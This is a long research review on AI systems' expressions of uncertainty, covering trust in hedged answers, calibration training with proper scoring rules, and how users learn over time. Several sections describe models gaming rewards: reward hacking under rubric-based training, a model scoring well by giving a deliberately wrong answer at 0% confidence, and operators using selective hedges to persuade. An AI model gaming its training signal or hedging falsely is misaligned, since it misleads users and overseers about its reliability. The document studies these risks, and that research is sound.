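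Other experiments with AI found that admitting doubt did not increase trust, or reduced it. In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges made people less keen to use the system again and did not noticeably change how competent or well-meaning they thought it was. When Nahar and colleagues had an AI decline some questions, people's overall rating of it did not significantly change. In the word game, high uncertainty did worse than medium.

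Studies have therefore not established that AI systems generally gain trust by admitting doubt. There is better evidence that a system loses less trust over a wrong answer if it hedged. The evidence for this narrower effect is reasonably good for human speakers, and Warren and colleagues' results for chatbots point the same way, though less clearly.

That protection depends on users finding out about the error. Someone who waters a snake plant every day on a chatbot's advice may realize the advice was wrong when the plant starts to rot, but many people who ask about history or the law will never discover that the answer was wrong. They are like the participants in Sah and colleagues' study who received no feedback, who rated confident advisors higher and were influenced much more by them, whether or not the advisors were right.

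## Can shown humility be exploited or gamed?

A speaker who hedges tends to lose less credibility if the answer is wrong. Anyone with a reputation to protect therefore has a reason to hedge, whether or not they have doubts. Hedging is also easy, since writing "I'm not sure" takes no knowledge and almost no effort.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and doesn't commit the sender to anything. Cheap talk can be informative when both sides want the same thing. Two friends trying to meet can believe each other's directions because neither gains from lying. When interests differ, a message is informative only if sending a false one hurts the sender more than sending a true one. For example, a warranty offering five years of free repairs costs the maker of a sturdy washing machine little and the maker of a flimsy one a lot, so buyers can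 learn something about the machine from the offer.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people were less keen to use a system again after it had said "I'm not sure". But a false hedge puts people off no more than an honest one unless somebody notices that it is false.

Users often can't tell whether a model is reliable unless they learn the correct answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model. In one of their experiments, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the participant was confident in. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation gave in 67% of the time if the model had previously been right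 and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment tested advice rather than hedges, but a false hedge should be even harder to catch. If an AI says "I'm not sure" and its answer turns out to be right, a user can't tell from that answer whether the doubt was honest.

### What misplaced hedges do

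Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes/no questions, gets 80 right and hedges 20 of its answers. The table shows how users' scores depend on which answers the chatbot hedges. A user who accepts every answer scores 80. The last two columns give the scores of users who accept the unhedged answers and either reverse the hedged ones or look them up, assuming that looking them up always gives the correct answer.

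| Where the 20 hedges fall | Unhedged answers that are right | Hedged answers that are right | Score if the user reverses hedged answers | Score if the user looks them up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 on errors, 5 on right answers | 75 of 80 (94%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 90 | 95 |
| At random | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 68 | 84 |
| All on right answers | 60 of 80 (75%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 60 | 80 |

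In all three cases, a user who assumes the hedges are honest, as in the top row, will believe that 94% of the unhedged answers are right. If the hedges all fall on right answers, that user expects five errors among the unhedged answers and gets 20. The chatbot uses the same words equally often in every case, so a user who never learns which answers were right can't tell which case applies.

The harm also depends on how the user responds to hedged answers. Reversing them helps only if more than half are wrong. Looking them up never leaves the user with more errors than accepting every answer, but it can waste effort on right answers while wrong answers without hedges go unchecked.

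Hedges can be misplaced without anyone intending it. The unprompted hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* were already much closer to random placement than to the top row. The question is whether someone could profit from misplaced hedges, or whether training could produce more of them.

### Hedging to persuade

Kim and colleagues warn that expressing uncertainty could increase overreliance if it makes a system seem more trustworthy than it is. They suggest that hedges may make a system look more transparent, and that first-person hedges may make it seem more human. They present overreliance as an unintended consequence, but a chatbot's operator could seek it deliberately. For example, a furniture shop's chatbot might hedge about delivery dates and shades of blue, then state flatly that the most expensive mattress is best for a bad back. The hedges would make it seem candid without losing the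 shop a sale.

People already learn to hedge for effect. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator*, the marketing researcher Jonah Berger advises against saying a colleague's idea "might not work". He prefers "This could work, but we need these three things to happen first", because specifying the uncertainty makes the speaker seem more confident and builds trust. Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Oba and Berger that "probably" persuades people more than "possibly", so hedges seem to persuade more when they express less doubt.

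Experiments with AI persuaders give little sign that hedging makes them more persuasive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered people bonuses for talking quiz takers into particular answers, some right and some wrong, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same task with other quiz takers. Quiz takers chose a wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% of the time when a human did.

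Claude hedged less than the human persuaders, but how much a persuader hedged did not predict how often people complied. People complied more often with persuaders who used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". Claude used more of these words than the humans did, and in the statistical analysis they accounted for about 1.5 points of its overall 7.6-point lead.

This is a correlation, because the researchers did not vary the wording. They also counted words from a list without checking how the persuaders used them. DeepSeek v3, which they tested in a follow-up, used such words more often than Claude but was not significantly more persuasive overall than the humans. The results don't prove that confident wording persuades people, but they also don't support the idea that hedging does.

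Jones and colleagues studied the related habit of acknowledging the other person's view with phrases such as "I get why you'd think that, but…". Their models did this more often when arguing for a false answer. Attempts that used these phrases were less likely to persuade, perhaps because the models used them mainly on people who were resisting. This link disappeared when the analysis accounted for other strategies. Flattery predicted success more reliably.

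*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a humble manner can win people over. The researchers took replies to people who had asked on Reddit whether they had behaved badly. Each reply said yes. A language model rewrote the replies to sound more "receptive" by acknowledging the other person's perspective, stressing common ground, putting things positively and hedging. The 200 participants thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to the receptive version, and they would rather ask its author for advice themselves.

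Rewriting replies raised their quality ratings by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale when a person had written the original, but by only 0.13 points when a model had. The human replies often used harsher language, so they had more room for improvement. Hedging was only one of the changes made in the rewrites, and the study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

Deliberate hedging could therefore plausibly make a chatbot more persuasive, but no experiment has shown that it does. Selective hedging, as in the furniture shop, has the most support, because hedging some statements in the *REL-A.I.* trivia game made others more convincing. But players in that game could judge the statements only by their wording.

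An outsider could also try to exploit users' trust in an accurate display. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) simulated people who rely on an AI more after it succeeds and less after it fails. Attacks that caused errors when reliance was high did more damage with fewer interventions, and attacking more often did not always do more harm. Similarly, a single false "high confidence" could be more dangerous after weeks of accurate confidence scores. This risk is still speculative because the users in the study were simulated.

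### What graders reward

Training could produce false humility without anyone planning it. A reward model scores answers by predicting what people prefer. If it gave extra points to any answer containing "I may be mistaken", the language model trained with it would learn to write the phrase even when the answer was not in doubt.

Current reward models tend to have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *One Bias After Another*, using questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and left others direct. A good reward model should rank direct right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers. All five preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer reduced their accuracy in picking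 it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this bias comes from human raters, who penalize answers that admit uncertainty. But in the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined, hedges were only slightly more common in the answers that raters rejected. Reward models may have exaggerated a weak preference or picked up the bias in some other way.

Fein and colleagues reduced it by finding and removing the direction in a reward model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones. The reward models then tended to score hedged wording higher on questions they had judged wrongly, and direct wording higher on questions they had judged correctly.

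Training against overconfidence could go too far and end up rewarding expressions of doubt whether or not they are warranted. A similar overcorrection has happened with length. Earlier reward models favoured long answers, so developers trained newer ones not to. Fein and colleagues found that some of the newer ones now penalize length so heavily that they score short wrong answers above long correct ones.

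Models could also learn to game shown humility when they are trained with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain that a grader uses to score each answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after such training. Strong AI judges preferred the trained model's answers when they applied the rubric, but similar judges preferred the original model's answers when they compared overall quality. The rubric had rewarded completeness more directly than it penalized padding, irrelevance and factual drift. The study did not test hedges, but a rubric item such as "acknowledges uncertainty" would have the same weakness, since a model could satisfy it by adding one stock sentence to every answer.

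Models can produce stock expressions of humility. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 150 human essays with 75 written by four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' essays contained about twice as much "performed hesitancy", meaning language that sounds uncertain without tying the doubt to any evidence. But the models had been instructed to engage honestly with uncertainty and the human writers had not, so the result may show how models respond to a request for humility more than how they write by default.

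A model can also learn misplaced modesty from its training text. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese that expressed uncertainty in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. In the old texts, officials often say "This foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed and confident answer. The model seems to have copied this formula when answering familiar kinds of question, and to have invented unhedged answers to unfamiliar ones. The paper calls the difference suggestive, because the figures come from seven snapshots of a single training run.

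One plausible risk is that training will reward humble wording regardless of the facts. However, reward models have been found to be biased against hedges, and tests are often graded in a way that rewards guessing, which also discourages hedging.

### Warnings on everything

Many chatbots permanently display a notice that they can make mistakes. In the example with 100 answers, this amounts to hedging all of them. The notice may remind users that the system is fallible, but it doesn't show which 20 answers are wrong.

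A general notice that a system "may contain errors" has an advantage for the operator over hedging particular answers. The notice is true of any imperfect system, whereas hedging a right answer or failing to hedge a wrong one is a visible mistake. If someone follows a wrong answer, the operator can point out that it told them to check. This gives the operator less reason to find out which answers are doubtful and leaves the checking to users, who may be less able to do it.

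Because of their design, these notices do not separate right answers from wrong ones. People fear that they also shift blame, but so far this is only a fear. Researchers could test it by showing people a case in which someone acted on a wrong answer, varying whether there was a disclaimer, and asking who was at fault.

A general warning can also help readers. The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested seemed to help people with law-school questions, but not with estimates. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), randomly selected participants received a general warning before they talked to a language model that was trying to change their attitudes or beliefs. The warning offered some protection. Since the model was trying to persuade everyone, greater resistance alone would not show that people had become better at telling sound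 arguments from unsound ones.

### Making false doubt costly

The main response to these problems is to penalize false doubt during training with a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule sets a penalty based on the confidence a system states and whether its answer is right. The rule is proper if the system minimizes its expected penalty by stating its true chance of being right.

The best-known example is the Brier score, whose penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. Suppose a system is right 60% of the time. If its stated confidence is always 60%, its penalty is 0.16 when it is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, or 0.24 on average. If its stated confidence is always 90%, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.81, or 0.33 on average.

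False modesty costs just as much. If the same system says "30%", its average penalty is also 0.33. In general, a system that has probability *p* of being right and states confidence *q* can expect a penalty of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The left-hand term depends only on how uncertain the answer is. The right-hand term is the penalty for overstating or understating confidence. Unlike cheap talk, a hedge therefore carries a larger penalty when it is false.

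Under the rule, a chatbot also scores better if it hedges on the answers it gets wrong. If we read each of the chatbot's 20 hedges as "25% sure" and each unhedged answer as "94% sure", its average penalty is 0.08 when 15 of the hedges fall on errors, 0.24 when they fall at random and 0.29 when they all fall on right answers. Saying "80% sure" every time would be perfectly calibrated, but the average penalty would be 0.16.

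Some natural-looking penalties don't have this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, a system that is right 60% of the time would have an average penalty of 0.48 for saying "60%" but only 0.40 for saying "100%". *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two recent training methods whose rewards are not proper, one of which uses the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Under such rewards, a model may score higher by misstating its confidence.

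A model can game even a proper scoring rule if that rule is the only reward. It could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. To prevent this, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give one point for a right answer and subtract the Brier penalty. A model that states its true probability of being right, *p*, can expect *p*² points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average and one that is certain to be wrong earns nothing. The paper proves that the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

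Logarithmic scoring is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with 60% confidence would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 points on average, so the model would score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from the fact that users differ in how sure an answer must be before they want to see it. Kalai and colleagues proposed that a user who requires confidence *t* should gain one point from a right answer and lose *t*/(1 − *t*) from a wrong one. Multiplying both by 1 − *t* keeps the loss bounded, making the gain 1 − *t* and the loss *t*. A model that states confidence *q* answers every user whose threshold is below *q*. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer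 and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is the reward Damani and colleagues use. The reward therefore measures how useful the stated confidence would be to a wide range of users, provided they take it at face value.

### What this training achieves

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and six unrelated question sets. In a separate run, they trained the model on mathematics. The table compares ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, with training that includes the Brier penalty.

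| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions | Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six unrelated sets | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | With Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Ordinary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | With Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier penalty made it better than chance, with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, lowering its calibration error on similar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

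The training improved calibration more than it improved the usefulness of the confidence numbers to a user. An AUROC of 0.69 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7, which is within the range Kumaran found for models without this training. On unfamiliar questions, stated confidence still differed from actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. Damani and colleagues also note that the model could still give high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

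Other researchers have adapted the approach. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier score to models that pick their confidence from a fixed set of tokens, and proves that a model scores best by choosing the token closest to the true probability. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning to the confidence it states in its answer.

### From numbers to words

A scoring rule needs a number, and "It could be Nouakchott, though I'd double-check" doesn't contain one. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a fixed table to convert numbers into phrases, so confidence between 20% and 30% becomes "unlikely" and between 30% and 40% becomes "somewhat doubtful". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) instead starts with 10,000 uncertain expressions, drawn from a larger set written by language models, and gives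 each one a number by averaging people's ratings of its confidence from 0 to 100.

A score based on the average reader can hide a lot of disagreement. Zhou and colleagues' participants split evenly over the phrase "I'm pretty sure it's", so an average would describe neither half well.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence. A second model then rewrites the answer with suitable hedges. Training the hedges directly would risk a model that repeats a few stock phrases, because the usual measures don't penalize repetition. Human judges preferred the rewritten answers to those of the strongest rival method in 96% of comparisons on average, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. These preferences don't show whether the hedges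 improved people's decisions.

The main target of this training is also faithfulness, meaning that stated confidence should match how often the model gives the same answer. The reward also includes accuracy and ordinary calibration. With faithfulness alone, a model could express high confidence in a mistake it makes every time.

### What users infer

A chatbot can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated on the questions a particular person asks. Suppose it says "80% sure" about everything, and is right on 95% of film questions and 65% of drug questions. If people ask equally many of each, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but a patient who asks only about drugs gets a number 15 points too high. A Brier penalty would reward the model for giving different confidence levels for the two subjects, but only weakly, since the average penalty would fall from 0.16 to about 0.14.

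A scoring rule also affects only the text it scores. An operator can still instruct a well-trained model to sound modest, delete its hedges about the operator's own products, or add a notice to every reply. To catch this, an auditor would have to check a sample of answers and score the wording that users see.

Even accurate wording may not produce accurate beliefs. When Poelitz and colleagues placed hedges only on wrong moves, people rated the AI as sounding 50 points less confident on those moves, but lowered their estimate of the chance that it was right by only 17 points. Damani and colleagues cite a method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues that addresses this gap more directly by basing a model's reward on how confident a listener becomes after reading its answer. The listener is another language model, so the method works only as well as that model predicts what people will believe.

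## Do people learn over time which expressions of doubt to believe?

A regular user might learn how well a system's expressions of doubt match its accuracy. The user can start accepting answers that begin with "I'm not sure" if they nearly always turn out to be right, and put less trust in "90% sure" if answers marked that way are often wrong. Most experiments on displayed uncertainty last one session and don't reveal which answers were right, so participants have no chance to learn this.

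Learning which expressions of doubt to believe takes many answers. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time and hedges at the rates found in *Wrong with Confidence*. Its hedged answers are then right 51% of the time and its unhedged ones 73%. A researcher would need to check about 300 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A user can act on weaker evidence, but the developer may replace the model before the user has gathered much. OpenAI has already retired GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used in their first experiment on trust in AI assistants.

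Users also learn many outcomes late or never. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or dietary advice take time to appear, that a job application can fail for many reasons, and that some historical and political questions are never settled.

### What a few confident errors do

In an early experiment, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, 2023) showed each participant 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence percentage. They invented the questions so that nobody could look up the answers. For each answer, participants said whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on their verdict, and immediately learned the outcome.

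The AI was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. One group saw only answers like these. For another group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but had confidence scores of 70% to 100%, and the remaining 45 were normal again.

After the five confident errors, people bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the group that saw no such errors. They judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%, and their winnings grew by 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2. A third group saw the AI give five correct answers with very low confidence. Their bets fell less, but their winnings grew by only 4.2 cents per question, so the AI's underconfidence reduced earnings nearly as much as its overconfidence did.

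In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct verdicts up to question 40 | Correct verdicts after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
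| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five or more confident errors, people's verdicts improved again but their bets hardly rose. Participants were betting on their own verdicts, including verdicts that the AI was wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI, but a small bet shows more directly that people doubted their ability to read the confidence scores. That doubt cost them money, because a correct verdict won as much as an incorrect one lost, so anyone who was right 90% of the time should have bet the full 10 cents.

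Confident errors in one subject also lowered people's bets in the other. When the errors occurred only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions in that subject and by 0.53 cents on questions in the other.

Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the recovery as very slow, but the whole experiment took an average of 6.7 minutes. Trust did not recover over a few dozen more answers, and an experiment this short can't show what would happen over weeks. The normal confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones far better than those of real language models do, with an AUROC of about 0.96, so five exceptions would have stood out.

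### Learning to correct a biased score

People learn more easily from a confidence score that is always too high than from one that suddenly fails. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge 50 answers from an AI that supposedly counted coloured dots. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned the outcome after each judgment.

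For one group, the best cut-off for accepting the AI's answer was 50% confidence. It was 75% for a second group, because the AI was overconfident, and 25% for a third, because the AI was underconfident. For the fourth group, the AI was probably right when its confidence was low.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first ten answers | Correct judgments, last ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
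| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with the overconfident AI had learned to correct its confidence scores, accepting 92% of its right answers and only 19% of its wrong ones. In the city-photo experiments by Li, Yang and colleagues, by contrast, a general statement that the AI was overconfident made people follow less of both its right and its wrong advice. Practicing and seeing the outcomes may teach people how much to correct the scores, which that statement did not.

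People had much more trouble learning to use reversed scores, where higher confidence meant an answer was more likely to be wrong. In the group shown these scores, 44% of people were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 answers, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People start out believing that higher confidence means a better answer, and many did not give up that belief.

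These results show what people can learn from an unusually clear signal. An ideal observer could have correctly judged whether an answer was right 97% of the time, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99. For the eight language models that Kumaran tested, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.77. With scores like those, many confident answers would be wrong and many doubtful ones right, so users would learn much less from each outcome. Li and Steyvers also note that delayed or missing feedback would make learning harder, and that their participants had no chance to form their own opinions.

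### Learning how good a system is, but not when

Users may instead learn only roughly how often a system is right. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) studied this with 1,224 people who predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, people made a prediction, saw an AI's prediction with a confidence score, and gave a final answer.

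Before starting, people read that the AI had been right on either 60% or 90% of earlier cases. After the first 20 cases, they learned that it had been right on either 55% or 95% of them. Everyone saw the same predictions for the last 20 cases, and 80% of those predictions were right. Throughout, some people saw confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and others saw scores between 0.8 and 1.

In those last 20 cases, the accuracy people had observed mattered most. People who had seen the AI do well were more likely to switch to its prediction (by 0.75 standard deviations) and said they trusted it more (by 0.77). High confidence scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be right (by 0.56 standard deviations) but had no detectable effect on how often people followed them. Similarly, the effects of the confidence indicators that Warren and colleagues tested disappeared once people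 knew whether the answer was right.

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as the model's estimate. The experiment's design could also explain the result. People received only one total for the first 20 cases, so they couldn't learn whether the more confident predictions had been right more often. Each person also saw only high confidence scores or only low ones, and so had little reason to treat one prediction differently from another. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where each person saw confidence levels from 50% to 100%, people did follow the AI more when its confidence was high.

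People need to find out the correct answers even to learn whether an assistant is generally reliable. Jones and colleagues found this when their model argued against answers that people were confident in, and also in two earlier experiments, where people had five conversations and were unsure of their answer in the last one. When people found out the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had argued for the right answer in the first four persuaded them in the fifth 95% of the time, compared with 61% for a model that had always argued for the wrong answer. When people didn't find out the correct answers, the figures were 90% and 89%.

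The model persuaded people easily from the start, and only evidence of errors made them harder to persuade. Tenney's witnesses likewise benefited from sounding confident until an error came to light.

Even without outside feedback, users can judge a model by what they already know. In the first conversation, about a question people felt sure of, the model changed their minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. People who were not told the outcomes also rated the always-wrong model as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But they did not resist the always-wrong model more on the fifth question, which they knew little about. So a user who catches a chatbot's mistakes in a familiar subject may still accept its answers in an unfamiliar one.

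### Weeks instead of minutes

Few studies follow users for weeks, and those few only partly address the question. *Missing Pieces*, a field study of gig drivers, has the most realistic outcomes because drivers could compare the tool's estimates with what they earned. Their trust in the tool and willingness to rely on it depended on how accurate they thought its estimates were. Hedged wording made them more willing to rely on the tool even when they had little trust in it.

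The hedge in that study replaced "it is estimated that you will earn" with a statement about what "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average, which is closer to explaining a forecast than to admitting doubt. The study also tested four versions of the tool with only 51 drivers. Even with real earnings to compare, drivers would learn slowly whether to believe the ranges. The ranges ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past earnings, so one result in five would fall outside them even if they were accurate.

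Long use of an AI could also weaken the skills people need to check its answers. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real or fake and discussing them with an AI. The AI's help raised their accuracy by an average of 21% during the sessions, but by week four their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The study did not test displays of doubt, but it is a reason not to assume that experience with an AI makes people better at judging it.

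### What users do in real conversations

Records of real chats cover far more people than any experiment. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 answers and users' replies to them, from 98,007 conversations in two public collections. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025. A language model classified each reply as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). Users questioned 28.7% of the checkable answers.

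Uncertain wording was only weakly linked to how users responded. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the odds that users checked it rather than accepted it were 10% higher, and the odds that they challenged it rather than accepted it were 4% higher. Both odds were about 24% higher when the chatbot suggested that the user verify something. When the chatbot refused a request, the odds of checking were 83% higher and the odds of challenging were about twice as high.

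The pattern also depended on the task. In conversations about technical problems, users checked uncertain answers slightly more often but challenged them less often. Perhaps a hedge there leads the user to ask a diagnostic question instead of arguing. In general, the topic and purpose of a conversation predicted the user's reaction better than the chatbot's wording did, though neither predicted it well.

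The conversation logs provide only weak evidence that disputing one answer makes people warier of the next. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, but this is mostly because some conversations contain more questioning throughout. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. When Biswas and Lin compared answers within the same conversation, the link was much weaker, with estimates from about −3 to +8 points depending on the method and the length of the conversations.

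The logs do not record whether an answer was correct, so they can't be used to tell whether users questioned the incorrect ones. They also do not record clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so a user who checked an answer on another website and then carried on counts as accepting it. Users who left without replying are missing altogether. The analysis tracks conversations rather than people, so it can't show whether someone learned over several months which hedges to take seriously. One reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's "checking" and "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such messages the model had missed.

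### Warnings that never change

People can learn to ignore a warning they see repeatedly, an effect psychologists call habituation. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested warnings about AI risks in a browser extension, cites computer-security research in which users paid less and less attention to repeated warnings and followed them less often. Todkar suggests that habituation may also happen with AI disclaimers, but did not measure it. *Safety Nudges* calls for longer field trials to find out whether people keep noticing useful warnings once they are no longer new.

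Users are partly right to ignore a standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes", because it appears with right and wrong answers alike. The same experience that would teach them to heed an accurate hedge would also teach them to disregard this notice. They could learn to ignore poorly targeted hedges too. The chatbot that hedges at the rates in *Wrong with Confidence* is right on about half of its hedged answers, so a user who checked them would often find nothing wrong.

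In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes, and they gave vague reminders of this low ratings. They preferred wording that told them what to do, such as "double-check for accuracy", and some wanted to be told how. However, people may like an instruction without following it.

A warning can fail before people have had time to tire of it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 people saw AI-written paragraphs meant to express their political views. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before they could edit the AI's paragraph, and again before they chose between versions. Some warnings were quite specific, such as one saying that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. Without a warning, people edited 23.1% of the AI's paragraphs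 and strictly preferred the AI's writing to their own 57.8% of the time. No version of the warning reliably changed either figure.

These people may have paid less attention because they had seen similar notices in other products for years, or they may simply have liked the AI's writing. To tell habituation from indifference, researchers would have to compare how the same people react to the first warning and the fiftieth. The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested seemed to help people with law-school questions, but nobody knows whether it would still help after a month.

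### Does easier checking do more than better wording?

A system can give people a quick way to check an answer instead of telling them it may be wrong. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The replies were written in either a more or a less conversational style.

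Some participants had no way to check the answer, and some saw only a small icon warning that it might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, which some had to click before continuing and the rest could choose to click. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Using the button made the information less credible to them, but seeing the icon alone did not.

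*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), an article from Penn State University, reports that nearly half of the people who could choose whether to use the button did so. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly 120 people had that choice. The rate is high for a voluntary check, but more than half still accepted or dismissed a health claim without using it.

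People who chose to click the button may already have been more sceptical, which would exaggerate its apparent effect. The group that had to click provides better evidence because people were assigned to it at random. Since the assistant was always wrong, the experiment can't show whether people who check still believe correct answers.

Giving people a way to check information helps little if they see no need to check it. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) varied the features of AI search results. They found that cues about verification did not make people more likely to verify the information, that credible sources made them less likely to do so, and that doubt about the information made them more likely to. Seeing a source may reassure people that they don't need to open it, much as Villavicencio and colleagues' step-level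 scores reduced checking.

Poelitz and colleagues' block puzzle allows the most direct comparison between letting people check an answer and hedging its wording. People who could see the board were much better at telling right moves from wrong ones (d′ of 0.90) than people who read a description with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty (0.25). Hedges worked as well as the board only when the researchers placed them on known errors. With the signals that real models provide, easier checking therefore helped much more than hedging. But people could check the moves at a glance, which is rarely possible with a medical or legal answer.

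Chatbots often make their answers harder to check than they need to be. In the exchanges that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of answers were flagged as appealing to research, experts or some other authority, though a small audit found that only about two-thirds of these flags were correct. Only 1.5% of answers had a link or other source that the user could open, but the saved records can omit sources that users originally saw. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who checked an AI's sources became better at deciding when to rely on it, though they still relied on it too much.

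Good wording can still help people decide when to check an answer, and each check shows them whether the answer was right. But checking only the hedged answers can mislead them. In the earlier example, a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and hedges 20 at random. A user who checks only the hedged answers will find that 16 of the 20 are right. They may conclude that the chatbot hedges too much and that its unhedged answers are even more reliable, but those are just as likely to be wrong (16 of 80). Checking ten unhedged answers, chosen at random, would reveal two errors on average.
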